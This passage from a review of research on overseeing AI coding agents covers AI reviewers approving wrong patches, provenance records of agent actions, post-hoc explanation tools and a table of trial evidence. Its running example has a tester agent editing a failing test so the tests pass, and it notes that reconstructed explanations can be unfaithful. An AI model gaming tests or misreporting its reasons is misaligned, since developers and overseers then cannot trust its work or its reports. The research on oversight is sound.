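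Across all settings, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those approvals their feedback described the defect. A developer who read only the verdict would have missed these descriptions, so the comments on an approved patch are worth reading. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, if the bug report didn't require the missing behaviour.

Familiarity with a project didn't seem to help. At medium effort, Opus accepted 64% of the wrong patches where it could reproduce the whole official fix from memory, compared with 27% where it could reproduce only part. The bugs with fully reproduced fixes may have been harder to review for other reasons. Opus wouldn't have memorized fixes to a company's private code, so the results there could differ.

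### Recording where each part came from

Aryan and Ekaputra built a small coding agent that writes a searchable provenance record as it works (*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*). For each action, the record can include the tool, file, time, result, preceding action, and any rule that blocked it. A developer can ask three kinds of question. The last column shows possible answers for the shop's discount rule.

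| Question | What the record returns | In the discount run |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this happen? | The chain of actions, with their tools and results | The old test failed, the tester edited it, and the tests passed |
| Why was this action refused? | The blocked action and the rule behind the refusal | Nothing, unless a rule protected existing tests |
| What did this affect? | Other actions that used the same file | The steps that opened the requirement file |

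The first answer alone could have led a developer to the edited test. But the record wouldn't show why the analyst wrote "100 euros or more". It links each action to the one immediately before it, which shows the order of the actions but not whether one influenced the next. It also traces effects only through shared files, so it would miss a requirement that one agent sent to another in a message.

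Aryan and Ekaputra ran the agent 15 times on one small Python repair task. It succeeded every time, and a typical query of the record took between 13 and 31 milliseconds. The record was therefore quick to search, but there were no failed runs to trace. They plan to compare how quickly and correctly developers diagnose a problem with the record and with ordinary text logs.

*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotLens, a design that reconstructs an agent's reasons after the agent has finished instead of recording them. An AI analysis summarises each changed file and, on request, lists the parts of the project that probably influenced a change. This works with any coding agent, but the listed influences are guesses. If the shop's agent had taken the free-shipping limit from an old test, CopilotLens might name the policy file instead, and the link to that file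 would make an unfaithful explanation look well supported. Ye and colleagues leave evaluation of the design to later work.

### What the trials measured

Of the trials in this section, only Meta's took place in working teams. The others don't show whether developers would still read HiLDe's highlights after weeks in which most of the defaults were fine, or investigate AutoCodeSherpa's rejections if half were false alarms. None of the trials here tested whether a team can use a provenance record to find the source of an error months after the run.

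| Remedy | Risk addressed | Kind of evidence | Errors caught, or only opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives at critical choices (HiLDe) | Accepting wrong code | Experiment with 18 people | Errors: fewer vulnerabilities in the finished code. Also opinions |
| Fixed-format reports | Misunderstanding a flaw or repairing it badly | Experiment with 25 people, without a free-prose group | Errors: correctness of repairs. Also opinions |
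| AI patches collapsed for reviewers | Slower reviews | Two randomized trials at Meta | Neither in numbers: time and patches applied, with some comments from engineers |
| Executable explanations (AutoCodeSherpa) | Accepting a wrong patch, or passing on a wrong diagnosis | Benchmark of 396 patches, without developers | Errors: 105 of 245 wrong patches rejected |
| Second model as reviewer | Accepting a wrong patch | 810 AI reviews of 90 patches, without developers | Errors: 12 to 30 of 55 wrong patches turned away, depending on the setting |
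| Provenance records | Losing track of where an error began | 15 runs of one small task | Neither: running time and query speed |
| Reconstructed reasons (CopilotLens) | Accepting code without understanding it | Design only | Neither: no trial yet |
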